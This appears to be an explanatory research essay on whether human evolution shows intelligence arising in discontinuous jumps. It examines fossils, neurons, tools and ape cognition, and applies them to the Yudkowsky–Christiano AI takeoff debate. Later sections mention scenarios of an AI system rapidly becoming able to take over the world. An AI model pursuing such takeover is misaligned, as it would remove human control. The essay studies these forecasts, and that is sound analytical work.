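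Other researchers see steps in much the same fossils. Gingerich found two phases of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, each following a long period of little change. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) describes a steep upturn with the appearance of *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago. *Grades and Transitions in Human Evolution* (Collard, 2002) sorts hominins into three grades and dates the one with the largest brains for its body size to between 500,000 and 242,000 years ago. But sorting species into grades produces steps even if the underlying change was gradual.

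For forecasting, the two camps are closer than they sound. Gingerich's growth phases lasted about 1.2 million years in total. If all the growth happened in those phases, brains doubled about every 620,000 years, or 25,000 generations. That is nearly three times the average pace, but still very slow relative to the creatures' lifespans.

Shorter bursts may have left no trace in the fossil record. Du and colleagues calculated that natural selection of typical strength should enlarge brains by about a fifth in 300,000 years, but brains within lineages grew more slowly than that in all but one of their intervals. They suspect that selection for larger brains was intermittent, occurring in episodes too brief to show up in fossils with a typical time resolution of 100,000 years. Gingerich's figures are consistent with this. Brain size changed from one generation to the next at about the median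 rate that biologists measure in living populations. That is more than a thousand times the long-run rate, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

Hominin brains kept growing, with pauses, for some two million years, which is unusually long. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite a survey of 251 sequences of fossil traits, only 5% of which were best described as sustained change in one direction. A later and more sensitive method raised the share to 13%. In most lineages, such change is either rare or too short-lived to detect.

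The later growth in brain size was gradual, but it was still a break from the earlier trend. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the brains of the earliest hominins, some seven million years ago, at around 350 cubic centimetres. Growth from there to McHenry's 384 for *A. afarensis* would have taken about 3.6 million years, a rate of one doubling every 27 million years. The later growth was some fifteen times faster. The comparison is very rough, because early skulls are scarce and McHenry's figure comes from three fragmentary specimens, one of them a young child's. Even so, hominins evidently walked upright with ape-sized brains for a long time before the main increase began.

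Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on how long a single advance may last. The tripling of the brain far exceeds the earlier trend if we count it as one event, but over shorter intervals the brain grew faster than before without any large jump.

### Neurons

Volume is only a rough guide to how many cells a brain has. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas.

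Herculano-Houzel's group concludes in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Its mass is as expected for a primate brain with that many neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, to those in the rest of the brain is also as expected, and some other primates have a higher ratio. The human brain is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. The group suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains the brains of other great apes.

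The human total of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its frequent repetition implies. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion, or about 2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate. Totals can also mislead because they don't show where the neurons are. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had under 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

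Some parts of the brain may also have grown more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites an old estimate that the prefrontal cortex, important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans but 17% in chimpanzees. According to the same paper, though, the human neocortex as a whole is the expected size for a primate brain as large as ours. Matching cell counts also reveal little about how the cells connect.

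The neuron counts weaken one version of the argument from past jumps, in which humans gained a new component that apes lack. They weaken Yudkowsky's version less, because he expects a modest change in design to bring a large gain in ability, and tripling an ape's brain while keeping the usual primate plan might be such a change. The counts cannot show how fast the tripling happened, because nobody can count neurons in a fossil.

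Some hominins with small brains also seem to have behaved in sophisticated ways. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* (2025) attributes mortuary practices to *H. naledi*, whose brain measured 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, but acknowledges that this interpretation may be wrong. If these interpretations are right, brain size is a poor substitute for direct evidence of ability.

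### Stone tools

Stone tools give more direct evidence of ability and span most of the period of brain growth. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026), the oldest known tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used the complexity of tools to find out when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that build up as each generation learns from earlier ones. They broke each way of making a tool into distinct steps, or procedural units. For comparison, they estimated how complex a tool could get without inherited know-how, using the tools of other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people chipped stone, and random flaking.

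ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results for three periods:

| Period | Procedural units | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Far above at the top of the range |

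The number of steps in the most complex technique rose by one between the first and second periods, then by eleven between the second and third. Measured between the periods' midpoints, the rate of increase rose about sixteenfold, or ninefold in proportional terms. Of all the evidence about ability, this comes closest to showing a break in trend. But the third period spans 600,000 years, and the ranges do not show how quickly complexity rose within it. Younger sites are also more common, so archaeologists have more chances to find an unusually complex technique.

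*Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) independently supports the low baseline, arguing that individuals could work out the earliest methods of striking flakes on their own. If so, hominins made tools for more than two million years without building much on one another's methods.

Other properties of the tools changed at other times. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that the length of cutting edge from a given weight of stone rose sharply early on, then levelled off by the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals. The number of steps was nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago. Stone blades kept getting smaller, most steeply when the other two measures were flattening, because small pieces are useful as parts of composite tools such as spears. The longest distance people carried raw stone grew about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres, although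 that comparison combines studies from different regions. The date of the jump, and whether there was one at all, therefore depends on which measure is used to track human technology.

### The human revolution

More elaborate tools do not show when people began to behave as they do now, with art, ornaments and long-distance exchange. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that this change was late and fairly abrupt, and thought a genetic mutation affecting the brain might explain it. In a passage reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he places the first fully modern behaviour in Africa roughly 50,000 years ago. He says that only remains younger than 40,000 years routinely imply the ingenuity, social organisation and ideas of historic hunter-gatherers. To accept claims of earlier art, he wanted fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects from sealed layers. This standard reduces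 the risk of mistaking a scratched bone for art, but it also favours later dates because older sites tend to preserve less.

*The revolution that wasn't* (McBrearty and Brooks, 2000) argues against a broader version of the idea, in which modern behaviour arose almost simultaneously across Africa, Europe and Asia 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Many of the supposed signs of this behaviour, such as blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance trade, appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in place and time. McBrearty and Brooks traced the first signs to the beginning of the Middle Stone Age, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. Klein also placed the origin in Africa, so he disagreed with them mainly about how quickly modern behaviour arose.

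In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) also reject the idea that complex behaviour appeared suddenly as a package, but they doubt that it built up steadily across Africa either. In their review, innovations appear in one region and not another, last for a while and sometimes vanish. They find no direct link between these innovations and a change in the brain, and give more weight to population size and contact between populations. The archaeologist John Shea goes further, arguing that East African stone tools from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago vary constantly with local needs and show no steady accumulation, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't*.

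Some researchers still argue that the change came late. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* (2019) contends that for most of prehistory, long periods of stasis, some lasting more than a million years, followed each innovation. Innovations began to add up about 100,000 years ago. Engraved plaques and complicated methods of hardening materials appear in southern Africa by around 80,000 to 70,000 years ago. Modern humans spread out of Africa about 70,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago every other hominin in the Old World had died out.

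Neanderthals complicate any explanation that depends on a mutation unique to our species. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* mentions pigments, perforated beads and burials associated with Neanderthals. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) replies that researchers still agree on interesting technological and symbolic differences between the two species, whatever they think about particular finds.

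On the whole, the African evidence counts against a sudden revolution in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of when the mental capacity arose. People at an older site without beads may still have been able to make them, so archaeology gives only the latest date by which an ability existed. People may have had the capacity for a hundred thousand years before their circumstances gave them much reason to use it, in which case an apparent burst of invention would reflect a change in those circumstances. The same uncertainty weakens the case that the capacity grew gradually, since innovations that come and go reveal little about whether it grew slowly or was there from the start.

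### Children and apes

Psychologists study this question by measuring how far humans now differ from other apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. *The lemur baseline* describes these tasks. Ten concern the physical world and include tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The other six are social and include copying a solution, following a pointing hand and working out what someone intends.

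The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, each succeeding on roughly two-thirds of the trials. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues took this to suggest that people start with special skills for learning from others. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

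The comparison has two well-known limits. Humans gave the demonstrations and cues, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the scores are weak evidence about the gap between adults.

The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and macaques performed much like apes, despite having far smaller brains. Ravens have also matched apes on a version of the tests. Equal scores on the physical tasks are therefore weak evidence that children and chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world.

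In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made a prominent case for a difference in kind between human and animal minds. They accepted that many animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but argued that only humans can reason about relations between relations. In one test of this ability, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and must then choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, with neither choice containing the original shape. Penn and colleagues thought that animals could pass even this test by noticing how varied a picture looks, without any idea of sameness. They saw the same limit in studies of analogy, cause and effect, and other minds, and proposed that a single underlying difference explained all these findings.

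In a reply published alongside the paper, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued that language for relations explains much of the difference between humans and apes, and that apes trained with symbols for "same" and "different" come closer to human performance. Later experiments with animals have also narrowed the gap. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical items, could then match pairs by their relation without further training. Penn and colleagues' objection about visual variety could apply to some of these successes. But if symbols and training can close part of the gap, comparisons between an educated human and an untrained ape partly measure upbringing.

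Even a true difference in kind would not show that the change was sudden. Every species that might have scored in between is extinct, which exaggerates the gap, as with the eukaryotic cell. No one can test whether *Homo erectus* grasped relations between relations, or did so only sometimes. The experiments measure the size of the gap, so other evidence is needed to show how quickly our ancestors crossed it.

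### What humans can do and what they have done

The most abrupt changes in human history were in our effect on the world. Humans spread out of Africa and the other hominins disappeared over about 30,000 years, less than half a per cent of the time since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. The acceleration of world output in Christiano's list came later.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that average brain size reached nearly 1,500 cubic centimetres late in the Old Stone Age and has shrunk since. Almost the entire increase in human power over nature therefore came after brains had stopped growing. Someone who inferred the pace of mental evolution from cities and factories would date the jump hundreds of thousands of years too late and think it far more sudden than skulls and tools suggest. The delay is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that smooth changes in a mind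 can have abrupt consequences, but it doesn't show how much of the increase in power came from changes in the mind and how much from what people learned from one another.

| | Measure | How sudden it looks | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans can do | Brain volume | Gradual, or in two long phases of growth, after a much flatter start | One doubling per 1.7 to 1.8 million years |
| | Number of neurons | About three times a chimpanzee's; speed unknown | At most about 7 million years |
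| | Steps in making stone tools | Nearly flat, then a marked rise | 3.3 million years, with most of the rise in the last 600,000 |
| | Art, ornaments and other modern behaviour | Patchy in Africa; a late burst on Klein's reading | From about 300,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| | Reasoning and social learning | Wide gap between living species; speed unknown | At most about 7 million years |
| What humans have done | Spread out of Africa and extinction of other hominins | Abrupt | About 30,000 years |
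| | World output | Accelerating, long after brains stopped growing | Doubling time down from 1,000 years to about 25 within two millennia |

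## Did evolution gain intelligence cheaply, or had it not been selecting for it?

Skulls and tools show how fast hominins changed, but they do not show how hard intelligence was to improve. A trait can evolve quickly because selection for it is intense or because it responds easily:

pace of change = strength of selection × improvement per unit of selection

Yudkowsky argues that minds kept responding well to selection throughout human evolution, so deliberate efforts to improve minds should still find large gains. Christiano argues that the selection itself changed. On his account, apes were under little pressure to become good at technology or science, so how quickly humans later mastered both is little evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that can do them.

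### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the improvement of minds as an investment. A mind can use some of its thinking to design better algorithms or acquire more hardware, which gives it more thinking to reinvest. The return on cognitive reinvestment is the ability gained in each round.

He illustrates the idea with the Chicago reactor of 1942. Its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons each neutron produced in the next round, was 1.0006. Some neutrons emerged only after a delay, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had produced the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The outcome therefore depends both on whether the factor exceeds one and on how long a round takes.

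In what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle, the factor for AI stays below one because each improvement in performance takes exponentially more work. An AI that puts w units of thought into improving itself gets back only log(w), and reinvesting that adds almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's leading evidence against a fizzle is human evolution. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but they did not. Natural selection also worked blindly, by much the same methods, throughout the history of mammals. Yudkowsky concludes that ability rose at least in proportion to total selection, and perhaps somewhat faster.

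He then considers the same curve when the mind itself supplies the effort. In a simple model, ability depends on the total effort so far, and new effort is added either at a constant rate, as under steady selection, or at a rate proportional to the mind's own ability.

| Ability grows with | Ability over time under steady selection | Ability over time if the mind supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
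| The logarithm of total effort | Slows sharply | Still slows sharply |
| The square root of total effort | Slows gradually | Rises in a straight line |
| Total effort | Rises in a straight line | Grows exponentially |
| The square of total effort | Accelerates | Grows hyperbolically |

If ability rises in proportion to effort, a self-improving mind's ability grows exponentially. That growth may be very fast, but neither the exponential curve nor the hyperbolic one has a break in it. So this part of Yudkowsky's argument supports an intelligence explosion but not a discontinuity. It also doesn't establish how fast the explosion would be, because nothing in hominin history determines how quickly an AI could apply its effort.

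The square-root case shows how much depends on the assumption of constant selection. If selection on brains strengthened steadily, returns that diminished this gently would still have produced linear growth in the fossil record. A self-improving mind with the same returns would gain ability only linearly.

Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change because he also expects a threshold between minds too weak to improve themselves and minds that improve themselves faster and faster. No hominin crossed this threshold, since none redesigned its own brain.

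### Brain size and energy

Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, a little above the ratio McHenry's figures give. He thinks most of the difference between the two species lies in the brain's algorithms. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if quadrupling an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. He concludes from the sizes only that human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain tissue on top of the better algorithms. This counts against theories in which every further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

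Yudkowsky makes a more ingenious argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking did little for survival or reproduction, selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

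Easier access to food could also explain the growth, without any change in the brain's algorithms. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other apes. Larger brains would still have had to bring enough benefit to justify the extra energy they used, so steeply diminishing returns remain unlikely for most of the period. Such returns are more plausible for recent times, because brains have shrunk since the late Old Stone Age. Yudkowsky accepts that the reproductive benefit of more thinking may have levelled off by then, and points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

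### Did stronger selection hide falling returns?

An obvious objection to the argument from timing is that nobody chose *Homo erectus* for being halfway between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. If most of the cognitive progress came before *H. erectus*, the short final stage would not support the argument. Yudkowsky answers that brain size appears to have grown steadily or at a somewhat accelerating rate, and that evidence of tools, fire and throats suited to speech gives much the same impression.

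He also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, hominins would have taken a very long time to get from a simple protolanguage to full grammar, and chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in the meantime. Evolution has produced millions of poisonous species and none has left all the others far behind, whereas only one species dominates by intelligence. The chimpanzee comparison assumes that chimpanzees were under selection for something like protolanguage, which Christiano disputes. Humans also had close competitors in other hominins until those died out.

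A more serious difficulty is that selection on intelligence probably grew stronger. The more hominins did with their brains, the more their success depended on having a better one. If selection had become a thousand times as strong after *H. erectus*, rapid progress could conceal a large fall in what each unit of selection achieved. Yudkowsky replies with two standard approximations from population genetics. For a mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N:

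chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading, which takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to about 2.2 million years. If the benefits of better brains had shrunk that much, brain evolution would have almost stopped, however much hominins competed over intelligence.

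The argument's weak point is that these formulas describe reproductive success, while the forecast is about cognitive ability. Yudkowsky concedes that the two can diverge under sexual selection. If everybody prefers the slightly cleverer mate, a tiny gain in intelligence can greatly increase reproductive success. The same holds for any contest in which beating a rival matters more than absolute ability. If hominins evolved larger brains mainly to outwit one another, reproductive returns could have stayed high while each mutation added less and less to their ability to solve problems. An AI improving its own code would not get a disproportionate benefit from being slightly better than its rivals.

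Yudkowsky also notes that if selection was strong, the gap between humans and apes would be the result of a great deal of selection with ordinary returns, rather than a little selection with enormous returns. This fits the argument for fast growth, but it is in tension with his emphasis in 2021 on a modest change that brought a huge gain in ability. His point that complex adaptations evolve in sequence could reconcile the two. A gene that is useful only alongside another gene can't spread until the other is common. Even intense selection could therefore build only a limited amount of new machinery in the few hundred thousand generations available, which may be why human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

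### From natural selection to engineering

The evidence from hominins matters for AI only if natural selection and engineers face related difficulties. Yudkowsky expects each step to be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection, although selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can imagine a complete design and correct its faults before they build it. Natural selection can reach a design only through intermediate forms that each work well enough to survive, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. One exception is the rotating part of ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use for energy.

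Suppose engineers take eighty years to build an AI as capable as *H. erectus*. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach modern humans, since natural selection took vastly longer to reach *H. erectus* than to go from there to modern humans. He acknowledges that everything up to *H. erectus* could be much easier for engineers than for selection, and the remainder only slightly easier, but he considers this improbable because nothing we have observed suggests it. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so engineers who could build that much of a brain ought to be able to build the relatively small addition.

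That reasoning applies best to engineers who build something like an ape's brain first. If the second stage turns out to be slow, Yudkowsky's fallback explanation is that engineers had matched *H. erectus* without building anything that resembled it, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. By 2021 AI had moved some way in that direction. In his exchange with Christiano that September, published as "Yudkowsky and Christiano", he said that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero had a "weirdly shallow" generality. Each was better than a chimpanzee across a wide range of tasks but less deeply intelligent. In a conversation with Ngo that year, Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. If AI acquires broad, shallow skills first, the order in which evolution built the brain is a poor guide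 to which stage will take longest.

Even if hominins gained intelligence easily, they might have crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. Perhaps humans can already understand anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky doubts this, since some people apparently can't learn linear algebra no matter how long they try, and no human can devise new mental machinery for a problem that their existing machinery can't solve. He is willing to believe that hominins crossed some thresholds, but not that they crossed all the important ones.

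### Christiano's alternative explanation

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* instead attributes the human jump to a change in what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee's life depends very little on designing tools, doing science or adding to a shared stock of knowledge, so selection for these abilities was weak for most of ape history. Simple changes to a chimpanzee might have greatly improved all of them, but offered too little immediate benefit to be selected. When conditions changed and these abilities became more useful, evolution quickly made the easy improvements.

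Two features of natural selection make such neglect likely. It cannot favor a skill just because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while many of the benefits of human intelligence go to groups. Someone who teaches a skill to the next generation may gain almost nothing from doing so, even if the skill eventually helps the group dominate a continent.

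Christiano infers from this that progress tends to be continuous on the measure a process optimises, but can be abrupt on others. He says the same is true of ordinary technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. Individual training runs may neglect a skill and then suddenly acquire it, as evolution did, but he does not expect this of the field as a whole.

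AI Impacts argues that if evolution had always selected for the kinds of success humans have had, there would probably have been recognisably humanlike but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains. The equivalent AI would be a mediocre but useful worker that arrives well before human-level AI. AI Impacts also doubts that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominins at what evolution did select for, which was surviving and getting on with others in the short term.

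Pope (2023) offers a related explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in how common different genes are. A species that starts to retain its learning across generations can therefore improve suddenly, for a reason specific to evolution.

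Christiano also uses his explanation to limit how much the human case should change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that natural selection would have produced a human-like jump even if intelligence were as smooth to develop as other technologies. The jump is then at most twice as likely if intelligence develops in lumps as it is if intelligence develops smoothly. Someone who gave lumpy intelligence a 20% chance beforehand should now give it no more than 33%. If the chance of a jump under smooth development is only 10%, the same person could go as high as 71%. Yudkowsky objects that theories devised to explain away an inconvenient case often deserve a low initial probability. Christiano thinks a difference in what was being optimised is a simpler explanation than an intelligence unlike every other technology.

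### Could AI developers overlook something too?

Christiano's reply assumes that developers will not miss simple, powerful changes as evolution did. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo assesses this assumption separately from the claim about apes. He gave a probability of about 50% that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about 30% that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is only about 15%.

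Ngo considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills. His rough probabilities for which matters most were:

- 45% that individual selection did not favour such skills, since language is useless without a listener and listeners can be deceived.
- 40% that they are not very useful until a species has enough general and social intelligence.
- 15% that they are too complex to evolve without those other abilities.

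If selection is the explanation, Christiano's reply works. The other two explanations would suggest that AI might also improve abruptly once it had the right supporting abilities, however hard developers had been trying before then. Ngo was not fully persuaded by the selection explanation, because chimpanzees and other animals have evolved altruistic behaviour that involves similar problems of trust. But he found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

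Developers have overlooked things before. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. He adds that a late discovery could have a larger effect in AI than elsewhere, because computing power keeps growing before it is found. The jump gets bigger with delay if more computing power makes the insight more valuable, but progress stays smoother if computing power can substitute for the insight.

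Ngo also points out that developers of modern AI choose a training objective and let an automatic process adjust the system to meet it, rather than designing most of the system directly. Developers may train on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that broader intelligence results, which would put them in much the same position as natural selection. But he notes that people can make up for skills an AI lacks, so a partly capable system is still useful, whereas an animal has to manage everything for itself.

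Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that Ngo had framed the question wrongly. He argued that simple changes to a chimpanzee-like ancestor must have been available, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. In his view, what evolution or developers were optimising for mattered, not how clever they were at optimising. Shah compared this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of long practice in physics. The student's ability in algebra jumps, while their ability in physics rises steadily. Someone who had aimed at algebra from the start would have shown no jump.

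Shah and Ngo then disagreed about a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred over many generations, always by choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than that of human ancestors. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the two would look similar, because the abilities involved might really depend on one another in a way that produces jumps. Nobody can run the experiment, but it isolates the disagreement better than the history of hominins does, because the breeders always select for the same thing.

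*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends the precedent by picturing all possible designs as a landscape in which height represents intelligence. Evolution can take only small steps across it, so if intelligence rose abruptly, the landscape must contain cliffs. A process that always heads uphill is more likely to meet a cliff than one that wanders, so aiming at intelligence directly might make jumps more likely. The essay also notes that AI researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence and, like evolution, use narrow substitutes. It still treats the human case as only weak evidence for a discontinuity. A reply beneath the essay argues that if evolution began selecting for general intelligence only recently, the quick rise might have been continuous from that point. The gradual growth of hominin brains makes this explanation at least as plausible as a cliff.

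### Cheetahs, robots and research

Yudkowsky's own answer to Christiano begins with how general human intelligence is. No ancestor needed the many skills required to build a nuclear plant, so evolution could not have selected for each of them separately. Hominins became good at chipping stone and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be capable of the rest. He argues that such general designs are therefore possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

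In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that developers who aim for generality should see a somewhat different curve, and he found it very plausible that AI would first become general with a simpler brain than a chimpanzee's. But he denied that this would leave years of moderate usefulness before anything more powerful arrived, since a developer could respond to the first exciting result by running the system on a hundred times as much hardware. He accused Christiano of treating smoothness as the default and then merely showing that each counterexample might not apply. He said Christiano should specify how results depended on investment for hominins and how that relation would differ for AI.

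Christiano compared AI taking over AI research to culture beginning to change faster than genes. He thought culture probably took the lead when the two were changing at about the same speed, and saw no reason to expect that it was already far faster. Likewise, AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. If progress then takes about a year to double, developers would see the change coming. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say when hominin intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, or measure real progress in AI well enough to graph it.

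In November Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again, using cheetahs as an example. Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a substance, G, that has to accumulate before it is worth much. A thousand years ago, humans could not outrun a cheetah by any means. An investor who wanted faster animals and could copy any good idea in nature would have put money into muscles and tendons and ignored human brains. By the time humans built cars, the contest was almost over. If AI went the same way, a general system would become better than specialised robots only about an hour before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky did not think so short an interval was the most likely outcome, but he thought investors might overlook the crucial line of research for similar reasons.

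Christiano accepted the evolutionary story but denied that it covered the important case. A cheetah competes with a human as a runner, but AI will also compete with the engineers who design robots and the researchers who design AI. Evolution has no equivalent, because the organisms it produced did not help carry out natural selection. He argued that long before an AI could take over the world, a mediocre version would be extremely valuable for speeding up research and would attract heavy investment. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI could replace people at designing robots, the world would be about to end or would already have ended.

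They also disagreed about how soon better brains become useful. Christiano thought human brains were far better than other animals' at controlling a body. He expected a human brain in an elephant's body to beat an ordinary elephant even without tools, perhaps after some practice. Yudkowsky found this strange and suspected that it might be central to their dispute. If better brains help with ordinary tasks right away, investors should notice general AI early. Christiano said that specialists in animal intelligence could change his mind, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had the evidence to settle the question.

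Yudkowsky observed that human evolution looked like a market in which one company won everything and had no competitors. Christiano agreed that this resembled Yudkowsky's picture of AI more than his own, but said that companies can pool money and staff, which species cannot. Another difference, from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, is that hominins pulled away from chimpanzees partly because their useful mutations could not spread to chimpanzees, whereas ideas in AI often pass between companies. The human case is therefore weak evidence that a leading AI developer would leave its rivals as far behind.

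### What hominins were under selection for

Yudkowsky's argument about returns holds only if selection on intelligence didn't strengthen enough to hide a steep decline in what a given amount of selection achieved. Christiano's argument depends on selection for the abilities behind technology and science having been weak in apes, and on progress having been fairly continuous once that selection strengthened.

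The timing of brain growth fits Christiano's view quite well. Hominins walked upright with ape-sized brains for several million years, then their brains began to grow perhaps fifteen times faster and kept growing without any large leap. A change in what selection favoured would produce that pattern, but so would a rise in the returns to intelligence if some early improvement made later ones more valuable, as Yudkowsky suggests in his energy argument.

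Brains had already more than doubled in size by about 600,000 years ago, when the most complex stone-tool techniques rose far above what individuals could work out alone. Elaborate technology was therefore probably not what made larger brains worthwhile during most of that growth. This supports Christiano's claim about what evolution was selecting for, but Yudkowsky would also expect it if brains that evolved for other purposes later proved useful for technology.

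Yudkowsky's summary of the argument refers to steady pressure from natural selection, but the fossil evidence supports this part less well. Du and colleagues suspect that selection for larger brains came and went. If so, brain size responded more readily to selection when it was present than the average rate of growth suggests, which would favour Yudkowsky's view of the returns. It would also mean that even hominins were often under little pressure to evolve larger brains, which is closer to Christiano's view of the selection.

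Genetic evidence might separate the two factors, but Yudkowsky's example comes from the wrong period. He cites a 2007 estimate that human genetic change sped up as much as a hundredfold after farming began. Much of that change may have involved digesting milk and wheat or adapting skin colour to different latitudes, and brains had stopped growing by then. Without measurements of selection on intelligence over the past three million years, Christiano's explanation remains a credible but unconfirmed alternative. The human jump therefore doesn't establish that intelligence increases in large, discrete steps, though that remains possible.

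### From bigger brains to bigger computers

A popular version of the argument from human evolution ignores selection and relies on brain size. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzees' and otherwise similar, so on this argument a comparable increase in an AI's size should turn a chimpanzee-like system into a human-like one. Training a larger model also takes more data, and if developers increase both in proportion, a model 3.4 times the size needs about 12 times the computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, and at that rate developers would reach a 12-fold increase in a little over a year.

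Even taken at face value, this arithmetic doesn't predict a discontinuity. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, AI goes through an increase of that size every year, so another would be on trend. A jump would require this particular increase to raise intelligence far more than the ones before and after it. Brain size alone gives no reason to expect that. Baboons and macaques, for example, do about as well as apes on some tests despite their much smaller brains.

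Brain size also explains too little about intelligence. Elephants have larger brains than humans, and the tiny-brained *H. floresiensis* may have made sophisticated tools. Yudkowsky reports a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ among living people. That corresponds to only 9% of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease may account for some of that 9%. Some people have brains 25% larger than average but are not superintelligent. The mathematician John von Neumann far outperformed his colleagues, though his brain was apparently not even twice the normal size.

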